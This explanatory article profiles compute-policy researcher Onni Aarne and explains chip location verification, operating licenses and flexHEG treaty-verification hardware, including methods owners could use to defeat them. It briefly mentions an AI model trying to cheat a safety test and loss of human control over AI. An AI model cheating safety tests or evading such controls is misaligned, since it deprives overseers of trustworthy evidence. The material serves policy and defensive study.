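# Onni Aarne: career and work on the governance of AI chips

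## Who is Onni Aarne, and how did he come to work on AI chips?

Onni Aarne is a Finnish researcher in compute policy, the branch of AI policy that deals with the specialized chips that train and run AI models. He leads research on the subject at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI. His best-known work is on security features that would let a government or other outside party check where a chip is and how its owner uses it. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, highlights two parts of that work in its profile of him. One is location verification, which checks a chip's reported location in a way that is hard to fake. The other is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed secure processor and enclosure that would make an AI chip follow updatable rules and prove that it did. He also worked with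 Tim Fist and Caleb Withers to write *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

The public record of Aarne's career consists mostly of biographies a few lines long, posted by organizations he has worked with, and one much longer account by a friend from his student years, so some dates below are approximate.

### Why chips became a lever for AI policy

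"Compute" is the field's term for the processing power used to train and run AI models. AI development also involves data, algorithms and trained models, but these are all information, which anyone can copy and send abroad at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and the advanced ones are expensive. Training a leading model takes a great many of them, and very few companies can design or manufacture them. A government that wants to influence AI development can therefore do so more easily through chips than through anything else.

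Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centers, or knowledge of them, to govern AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe how a government could use compute to see who is building large systems, steer resources toward uses it favors, and enforce restrictions on dangerous ones. They add that the same powers could bring new risks to society.

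The United States put the idea into practice in October 2022, when it restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. Lennart Heim, one of the field's main researchers, explained in a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that the controls concern chips for the data centers that train AI. Many people had misread the rules as a measure against weapons parts, but Heim said the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine.

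An export rule of this kind applies when a chip is sold. Once the chip has left the country, the exporting government has no routine way to tell whether the buyer still has it. This is one reason for interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features in or around a chip that help to enforce or verify rules about its use. Such features already exist for commercial purposes. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives two examples: iPhone hardware that aims to stop users from running apps from outside the App Store, and limits that Nvidia put on some graphics chips so that cryptocurrency miners would leave enough of them for gamers.

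In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), Aidan O'Gara and colleagues argue that a chip that could verify its location would give an honest owner an easy way to show that it still had the chip. Export controls might then not need to be so broad. They also argue that research cannot wait until policymakers know which rules they want, because changes to chips take so long to reach commercial production. That is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that any particular mechanism would be worth having.

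Much of what Aarne later proposed relies on two existing techniques. The first is attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its settings or the code it runs. Typically, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key at the factory. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with that key, and an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip, but not the owner.

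The second technique, confidential computing, runs code in a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read, with attestation of what runs there. Aarne explained its appeal and limits in an online comment on a proposal for protecting AI models on other people's machines. A developer may want a customer to run a model without being able to copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Encrypting the weights in storage is not enough, because the machine has to decrypt them to use them, and the customer could then read them out of memory. If the machine decrypts them only inside the protected area, the customer gets the model's answers but never sees the weights. Aarne pointed out that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, already supported this. He also warned that such protected areas are "only decently secure" and that nobody should count on them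 against a nation state. He added that a customer might get around the protection by training an equivalent model on the protected model's answers.

The warning also applies to chip policy. A protected area that is good enough for a commercial contract may fail when the chip's owner is a government, or a company with a government's help, and has the hardware in its own building. *Secure, Governable Chips* and the flexHEG proposal both have to deal with this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the H100 already has counters that track its calculations and data traffic, which engineers could adapt for governance. But it also cites an assessment that puts on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because there are no working prototypes.

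### Helsinki

Aarne earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki. His CNAS contributor page, *Onni Aarne*, lists both degrees without years. According to Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's *EA Finland* (2023), a history of the effective altruism movement in Finland by a friend who helped organize it, Aarne was a first-year computer science student in 2018 and was busy with his master's thesis in 2021.

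Aarne more likely came to chip policy through effective altruism than through either of his degrees, neither of which leads there in any obvious way. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He came to it around 2017 through an interest in philosophy, particularly Peter Singer's thought experiment about a drowning child. (Singer argues that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child in a pond, you should also be willing to give up what the clothes were worth to save one far away.) At a meeting in 2018, a visitor named Charlie Rogers-Smith encouraged him to revive the movement's dormant group at the university. Aarne had never run anything, but he took it on because nobody else at the meeting would commit the time.

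For two years he did nearly all the work. Around ten people met on the first Thursday of each month to discuss topics such as whether to donate now or later, using prompts that Aarne thought up on the tram. Hyvärinen acknowledges that he did not know how to delegate and that some attendees found the discussions too difficult. The group still grew during the pandemic. In the spring of 2021, it ran an eight-week introductory program that 34 people completed, and it began to operate as a national organization, with Aarne assisting a new coordinator, Karla Still.

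Aarne took part in an online discussion of whether the effective altruism movement should change its name. Writing as "an organizer of a university group", he thought the current name worked well for helping individual students, and suggested that "global priorities community" might suit research and policy advocacy better.

### Rethink Priorities

His first known job in AI policy was at Rethink Priorities, a research organization from the same movement. It had previously studied subjects such as the number of farmed animals, the moral weight of different species and the risk of nuclear winter. In November 2021 it announced that it was launching a program on AI governance and strategy. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, then recommended a grant of $2,728,319 over two years for expansion, apparently in March 2022.

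Aarne started at Rethink Priorities in 2022, according to Hyvärinen. He was one of the people who gave her feedback on the text before she published it. MATS also dates his work on compute policy from 2022. Hyvärinen recalls that the news made a job at one of the movement's organizations seem "very difficult" for a Finn rather than "practically impossible".

The month Aarne joined Rethink Priorities and his first position there are unknown. Rethink Priorities (2022) listed four people under AI governance among the permanent staff it had hired that year: Ashwin Acharya, Shaun Ee, Amanda El-Dakhakhni and Erich Grunewald. Aarne was not among them. The list was published before the end of the year, so he may have joined too late to be on it. Or he may have been one of the 13 fellows the organization took on in 2022 but did not name. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

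By the summer of 2023, Aarne was an Associate Researcher at Rethink Priorities who worked on "technical means of governing AI compute", according to *2023 Mentors*, a list from the ERA Fellowship, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. Acharya and Ee were mentors in the same program.

The AI governance team then had eleven people and had just narrowed its work to four subjects: compute governance, China, the practices of AI companies, and US regulation. Most of these workstreams were only a few months old. Aarne and Grunewald worked on compute governance, and a third post was open. Grunewald had been a programmer, most recently at a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency, and had degrees in computer engineering and interaction design from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

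The two men divided the subject between them. Grunewald was studying how the October 2022 export controls had affected China's access to advanced compute, including how many chips China could make itself and whether it could smuggle in controlled chips in large numbers. Aarne was investigating whether hardware-enabled mechanisms could restrict dangerous uses of AI and let developers make verifiable claims about their systems. The projects were related, because more smuggling would strengthen the case for chips whose location can be verified. But Aarne's question was broader, since a developer might want to prove something about its own model to a customer, a regulator or a foreign government even without an export ban.

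After the March 2022 support, Open Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant of $154,801 to Rethink Priorities for AI governance research "with a focus on hardware security features". The description closely fits Aarne's project, though Open Philanthropy does not name the researchers.

The team was changing its priorities at the same time. Governments and the public had become concerned about AI faster than it had expected, so it decided to pay somewhat more attention to governments and less to AI companies. Domestic legislation had seemed a remote prospect in 2022, but the team now thought it was worth working on alongside national security policy. It also wanted shorter projects that bore directly on decisions, and a little more advocacy for particular proposals, though it still meant to spend most of its effort finding out which proposals were good. It regarded these shifts as small or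 moderate. Much of its work was not public, which may partly explain why so little from Aarne's time there is available.

### The move to IAPS

Rethink Priorities then turned this line of work into a separate institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to its announcement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, it launched IAPS to reduce risks from the development and deployment of frontier AI systems. The announcement is undated, but it links to a longer IAPS statement of the same title that mentions work "planned for 2024", which suggests that it was published in late 2023.

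IAPS began with teams for AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. The compute team's task, described in almost the same words the Rethink Priorities team had used in June 2023, was to give a "fledgling field" a firmer footing in evidence and theory, inform current policy debates and develop more concrete proposals. Its immediate subject was again the effect of US export controls and how the government might improve them. Colleagues also moved to IAPS. The Federation of American Scientists profile *Shaun Ee* lists Ee as a manager there. By April 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Our Team* no longer listed an AI governance department.

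IAPS never fully separated from Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, which lends the institute its legal status as a charity. IAPS stated in 2026 that it remained accountable to the Rethink Priorities board and that Rethink Priorities staff ran its operations. But it raises money in its own name. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy general support* (2024) records a grant of $828,049 for salaries and other running costs, after a first round of support that January.

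Aarne's change of employer was therefore partly a change of name. The CNAS biography for *Secure, Governable Chips* describes him as a consultant with the compute governance team at IAPS who previously worked at Rethink Priorities, "another research nonprofit organization". The two present themselves as separate organizations, though legally they are much closer. The biography is undated, but if it is as old as the report, he had moved by January 2024. Why he became a consultant, after being on the research staff at Rethink Priorities, is not public. *Interim Report*, the August 2024 flexHEG proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, still gives IAPS as his institution.

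## What did he propose for tracking and controlling AI chips?

At Rethink Priorities, Aarne set out to learn whether security features in chips could restrict dangerous uses of AI. His fullest answer is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which he wrote with CNAS researchers Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and which CNAS released in collaboration with IAPS. Fist had also worked with Aarne's colleague Erich Grunewald on an October 2023 CNAS report about chip smuggling to China.

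### Rules inside the chip

Aarne, Fist and Withers think export controls are too blunt to rely on alone. A government that cannot track chips after they are sold has to restrict sales to whole countries to keep chips from a few dangerous users, so its own companies lose harmless customers too. Foreign buyers then have a reason to build supply chains without American technology, and AI developers and partner governments may turn against the policy. Smugglers still get chips through, though nobody knows how many. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported a CNAS estimate that about 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in one year, within a range from tens of thousands to a million.

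The authors instead propose on-chip governance, in which the chip enforces part of the rule. They describe two main tools, verification and operating licenses. In verification, the user makes a claim about the chip's work, such as how much computation went into training a model or which data the training used. A protected area of the processor, of the kind confidential computing relies on, backs up the claim, so an outsider can believe it without seeing the user's code or data. An operating license is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. If the license lapses, the chip stops working. The regulator could refuse renewal if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or had refused a legally required check.

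Their example design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module checks that the chip's software is genuine and up to date, including the firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. It also checks the chip's license, where one applies. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. Once only approved software can run, it can limit what the chip does and sign statements about the chip's work for outsiders. Owners would also have to install security updates, because a chip without the latest patch would not run.

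AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the features the proposal requires. Google uses such features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games use a security component called a Trusted Platform Module to stop players from cheating.

Such commercial protections can fail against a determined owner, so Aarne and colleagues classify owners by how hard they would try to cheat. A minimally adversarial owner would spend little on cheating and badly wants to avoid getting caught. A covertly adversarial owner would spend a lot but still wants to avoid getting caught. An openly adversarial owner, such as a hostile state, would spend heavily and does not care about getting caught. In these terms, Aarne's online warning about nation states implies that today's chips are not ready for openly adversarial owners.

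Aarne and his co-authors proposed introducing the controls in stages. In the short term, companies could use a firmware update to put an early form of operating license on exported chips, as an extra precaution for places where smuggling is likely. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves permanent marks for an inspector to find. Later chips would be tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspectors. They estimated that leading firms would need as little as 18 months, or up to four years, to develop adequate hardware security, counted from when the work began.

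Several of the six recommendations are meant to start that work. The White House would create an interagency group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by executive order, with the goal of building the mechanisms into every export-controlled data-center AI chip. The Commerce Department would offer chip companies "advance export market commitments," promises of future access to foreign markets in return for specified security features. For instance, a company might more easily get licenses to sell to lower-risk customers in China. Because the incentive would be access to sales the government now forbids, it would not require public money. NIST would also arrange support for research outside the chip companies, such as work on tamper-proof enclosures.

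The Commerce Department would grant export licenses according to a device's security features and destination. To test those features, the Department of Homeland Security would run programs that reward outsiders for finding flaws. A public prize for breaking the features on today's chips could come first. The State and Commerce Departments would work out common standards with allies, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the supply chain. The authors urged chip companies to develop the features early, since companies that had them ready would have an advantage when rules arrived.

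The operating license is the part an honest buyer has most reason to dislike. The authors say that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or back doors, and they would use it mainly on data-center chips. But they compare the license to the keys that unlock proprietary software, a kind of copy protection few people like. Even if its data stays private, a foreign company whose chips need regular permission from an American manufacturer or regulator has to trust that the permission will keep coming.

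The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, has argued that "trusted chips" distract from policy problems. The CNAS report gives this some support, because its mechanisms would still need a record of who owns each chip and, in some cases, physical inspections. Officials would have to organize both and still decide which customers deserve a license.

### Checking where a chip is

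Location verification is a narrower idea and closer to practical use. Aarne's main work on it is IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A later implementation plan with the same title cites the IAPS paper as "Brass & Aarne (2024)."

Brass and Aarne compare several ways to find a chip. The most obvious is for the chip to find its position by GPS and report it. GPS can be accurate to about three meters, but researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data center. A chip could instead report nearby cell towers, wifi routers or its internet address, which is accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in most cities. One researcher fooled such a system for less than $120. Measuring how long the chip takes to answer messages is far less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but it is harder to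 fake and probably needs no new hardware.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location (a "landmark") limits how far away the chip can be. Suppose the landmark sends the chip a random number and gets it back 10 milliseconds later, signed with the chip's secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the message can have traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the message went by optical fiber, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit is about 1,000 kilometers. A quick reply proves that the chip is near, because a cheating owner cannot send the reply faster than light. The owner can still delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, so a slow reply proves very little.

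The IAPS paper gives an example using real internet timings. A message from a chip in Tokyo reaches a landmark in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds. At fiber speed, the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka, so it can't be in China. The same message sent from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 kilometers. China is well within that distance of Osaka, so an official would have reason to investigate.

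If signals are assumed to travel at the full speed of light, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 kilometers from Osaka. Shanghai is slightly closer than that, so it can't be ruled out. A landmark in Tokyo would probably rule it out. The authors warn that honest chips would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time, because internet traffic takes detours and is slowed by congestion.

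Pinpointing a chip anywhere in the world is much harder than showing that it isn't in a particular country. The more precise methods use typical internet delays to estimate distance, and someone trying to cheat can distort the estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which Gill and colleagues shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers by delaying messages, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. An owner could also make a chip look nearer than it is by leasing dark fiber, a private cable free of the public internet's congestion. A lease between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometers apart, might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Dark fiber cannot defeat a distance limit calculated from the speed of light in fiber, though a faster radio or laser link might. An attacker who took over the landmarks could make them report false times.

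Brass and Aarne still thought the simple version, which only shows that a chip is outside restricted countries, was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Several dozen landmarks at most would probably be enough to cover the world, and the system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They compared it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

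All of this assumes that the secret key stays in the chip. If someone extracted it, a small computer in Osaka could answer every message on time while the chip worked in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this a real danger when the adversary has physical access, and propose identifying each chip by measurable hardware traits instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Until a method like this works at scale, location checks will be more reliable against ordinary smugglers than against a state with a good hardware laboratory.

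The loss of privacy seems modest by comparison. A circle hundreds of kilometers wide reveals little more than the country or region, and Brass and Aarne describe the system as a way for owners to make verifiable claims that gives no one else the power to monitor them invasively. They leave open who would run it and what oversight would protect civil liberties. They also suggest that regulators could later disable or slow down chips that fail the check, and mention region-locked printer cartridges as a precedent. With that addition, location verification would raise the same worries as the operating license.

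*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned implementation plan, is the clearest example of work that builds directly on Aarne's. It draws on interviews with seven professors and cites *Secure, Governable Chips* and the location paper. In the plan, landmark servers time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. Several landmarks then send a chip about 20 messages each, use the fastest time to estimate their distance from it, and combine those distances into a probable area. They repeat this over hours or days before the chip is flagged, so that one bad connection does not lead to an accusation. Greater precision requires more servers, and one project the plan cites used 450 landmarks just to locate devices in the United States to within about 100 kilometers. The plan also acknowledges that no location check would catch an adversary who rents chips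 in a permitted country through the cloud.

Fist also continued working on the subject. In December 2024, CNAS published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which he wrote with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. The report again starts from the difficulty of targeting export controls well. It is unclear what Withers did next on chip security.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

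By 2025 members of Congress and the general press were discussing chip tracking. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed. Foster wanted rules to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. On May 15, 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip companies to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

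The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department more discretion. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. It could choose location pings or settle for on-site audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

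The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The simple version of tracking is probably feasible, though. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s. Foster also says that Nvidia representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

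The effect on sales is harder to judge. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, to pass without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Six companies that specialize in tracking sensitive shipments, and might well gain business from the chip-tracking bill, argue in a letter that it would make American chipmakers more competitive. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes the letter from NBC News. Burga, Fist's coauthor, told Semiconductor Engineering in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too."

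Aarne, Fist and Withers had proposed that Washington loosen other controls in return for tracking, but Congress is moving the other way. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Act into the defense bill with two other export measures, and Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the other measures would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so chipmakers would lose sales as well as having to accept tracking.

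In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The software was optional at first, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require it for non-US "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

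On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

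Unlike the implementation plan, neither the Act nor Nvidia's software can be traced to Aarne. They resemble his proposals, but Foster and Nvidia's engineers knew enough about chips to arrive at similar ideas themselves. A stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027 may match Aarne's proposals most closely. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check of that license before the chip could connect, which is nearly the same as the operating license in the 2024 report.

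## How could chips help states verify agreements about AI?

An operating license suits export controls because one government sets the terms and foreign buyers have to accept them. An agreement between rival governments is harder because each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code, and no outside body exists that both would trust to do the inspections. Aarne's most ambitious work is a proposal to build this verification into the chips.

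This is the flexHEG, which he and his colleagues described in their 2024 interim report and developed in three reports of April 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, commissioned them. Part I, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, is an overview. Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. Part III, by Aarne and Petrie, is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

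Dalrymple's original concept was for chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by themselves, with no bugs and no way to tamper with them. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and the rules would limit the content of later rules. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not work like this. A chip can't observe its user's intentions. Nobody could justifiably trust new hardware enough to do without inspections, and inspectors have to know where the chips are. The 2025 reports therefore make automatic enforcement optional. In the simpler configuration, the chip only produces proof of what it has done, and governments punish violations through ordinary means such as sanctions.

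### The hardware

The main component is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, check them against a rule and sign a statement about the result. Its design would be open source so that every government could examine it.

A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. Its walls might contain a conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. The enclosure only has to reveal tampering if it is used for verification alone, but enforcement also requires it to disable the chip before the intruder can use it. It could do this by applying a surge of voltage, by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses or, more experimentally, by igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface.

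Petrie and Aarne favor putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can reach the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. An owner might feed false readings to a processor placed elsewhere, but could not send data to the chip without going through the interlock. It also treats the AI chip as a black box, so the chip's manufacturer has less to disclose. The quickest way to build an interlock would be to modify or replace the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data center. Amazon already uses its own version of this controller as a security boundary. Encrypting the traffic at this point would take the equivalent of about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power, compared with 11 percent for encrypting all the traffic between the chip and its memory.

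A single chip reveals little about a training run, because the work is spread over thousands of chips that each appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore have to work together. Before a run, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, generates a random session key and sends it to them encrypted. It then uses the session key to encrypt everything that leaves its chip, so a chip outside the declared group cannot read the traffic. In one version, the processors first request approval from an external authority, which gives the authority a record of every cluster. In another, they use a local list of keys and report nothing to an authority.

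The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules. The processor accepts a new version only if enough of the designated parties have signed it, and each version can expire after a set time, such as three months. When its firmware expires, a chip stops working or allows only a restricted set of uses.

### One rule, from treaty to chip

Suppose two blocs of states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Engineers write the limit into new firmware, which experts from both blocs review and both blocs sign. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures against keys that its makers installed at assembly and then loads the firmware.

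When a developer starts a training run, the chips power off and on again to clear their memory, and each chip's guarantee processor sets a counter to zero. The processor then counts its chip's operations during training. Before its chip sends data to another, the processor sends its full log of counts, and the receiving processor keeps the highest count it has seen for each chip.

The separate entries prevent double counting. For example, chip A might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If B reported only a total of 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again and arrive at 5,000. With an entry for each chip, A's log shows 2,000 and 1,000, which correctly add up to 3,000. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

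If the next operation would push the total past 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks it. In a verification-only scheme, the run could continue, but the developer could not produce a signed certificate that the model was under the limit. To prove that it had no illegal model hidden elsewhere, the developer would have to account for all its data center capacity, including time when chips were idle.

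The obvious way to cheat is to save a half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data, which resets the count. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors record a fingerprint of incoming data. Large amounts could enter only if an auditor had inspected them or if they were at least, say, three months old. They estimate that reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. A government could still do it, but would probably have fallen far behind by then.

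The count on the single chip is the least settled step. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor can obtain this count from the chip's performance counters, its instructions or its power use, but a skilled owner might falsify any of these. The guarantee processor could check the count by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne say a reliable running record of what the chips compute is the most important breakthrough still needed, and estimate that it would take about 24 person-years to develop.

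Even a perfect count would measure only how much computation went into a model, not how capable it is. Algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models, and a developer could combine several models that each stay below the limit.

### What states could agree on, and who could change it

Verifying limits on AI training is one of many possible uses for chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider the risks of misuse by groups such as terrorists, loss of human control over AI, unsafe military systems and sudden shifts in the balance of power.

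FlexHEGs would be of limited help against misuse. The chip could not detect whether a user searching a computer system for flaws wants to fix them or exploit them. It could still be set to run only near an approved location, or to run a powerful model only with its safeguards in place.

The case is stronger for loss of control, where governments might want to show one another that they are being careful. A developer could prove that it had tested a model at set points in training, or that it had spent a minimum amount of computation on supervising it. A state could also prove that one of its models had tried to cheat on a safety test, which rivals might otherwise take for a trick to slow them down.

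The military uses are more speculative. A country might want to prove that its drones require a human decision before they attack, but it would also have to show that it could not swap in an unrestricted chip when a war began. Aarne and Petrie leave that question open.

They contrast two kinds of promise about the balance of power. States could keep their AI capabilities roughly equal, for instance by capping training, sharing models or giving each bloc a veto over large training runs. Or a leading state could keep its advantage and promise not to use it against others, above all not to develop technology that would make their nuclear weapons useless. Leading states would much prefer the second, but a lagging state has good reason to insist on the first because its bargaining position will only get worse.

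If chips enforce the rules, much depends on who signs the updates. In the basic scheme, a small group of approvers, each a major state or bloc, must all sign any change. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Requiring every signature makes it hard for one government to impose its own political aims, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk decide how strict the rules are. A supermajority vote would be faster, but it would let other states outvote a major power, which would probably refuse to join on those terms.

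Because the firmware expires, every chip could shut down if the approvers can't agree on the next version, and any approver could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version. But then a majority might secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centers after agreeing to stricter ones. One remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that won't sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

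They also use a simple model of a two-sided race to examine whether a state would gain by cheating. The agreement is worth 1 to each side, and both catastrophe and losing the race are worth 0. A state that cheats first can expect W × (1 − d) × p, where W is the value of winning, d is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The state gains by cheating only if this expected value is more than 1. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, p would have to exceed 74 percent, which is unlikely if the other side detects the cheating quickly.

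The result depends heavily on those numbers. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the original 74 percent would become about 61 percent. They also write that if d is greater than 1/W, the agreement is stable for any value of p, but by their formula the threshold should be 1 − 1/W. The mistake doesn't affect their main example. The model helps show what an agreement would depend on, but it can't show that one would last.

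They conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules. A state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once, whereas under enforced rules it would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips.

### Would it work?

Petrie and Aarne concede that a national government can probably break into the best secure enclosures available today, but they argue that the system only has to make cheating expensive and risky. This argument is convincing for a limit on training, because a secret run would need thousands of altered chips, and inspectors, cameras or informants would have many chances to detect it. It is much less convincing for protecting a model from theft, since a thief may need to open only one enclosure.

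A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because a state could use it to remove the restrictions on all its chips at once. It could then refuse to sign updates for everyone else and become the only power not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie admit that this risk alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. The only good answer they offer is to choose verification instead.

Chips made before the scheme pose another difficulty. Aarne and Petrie propose an international census, followed by inspections and, where possible, the addition of flexHEG hardware. They expect the census to be fairly easy because a small number of companies own most of the chips. But it would probably miss smuggled chips, whose number is unknown, and a government that wanted a hidden reserve could report chips as lost. Time would help more than the census, since Aarne and Petrie estimate that a generation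 of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched.

States would also have to trust whoever makes the guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock down if the two disagreed. This is one of their better replies because neither bloc has to trust the other's processor. But both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, unless each bloc built an enclosure and they put one inside the other.

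The cost is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances and 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. Repairs could be a larger burden than the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians cannot easily repair chips in a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing in spare chips, but they acknowledge that this suits some network designs better than others.

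The last difficulty is that the governments running the system could abuse it. Aarne and Petrie reply that verification gives governments no new power to shut chips down, and that enforced rules would need the consent of several major states. Requiring consent would protect those states from one another, but it would do little for citizens if all the governments wanted the same restriction. A permanent list of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights, would protect citizens better. But nobody could reliably force owners to fix a mistake in it, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the system could include such a list.

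Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. That date was optimistic given their own estimates. Adding components to existing chips would take two to four years if all went well, while building the system into new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They estimated that a major development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. The one flexHEG prototype they mention measures a chip's power use and is much simpler than a sealed device that can count operations across a cluster.

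### From chips to data centers

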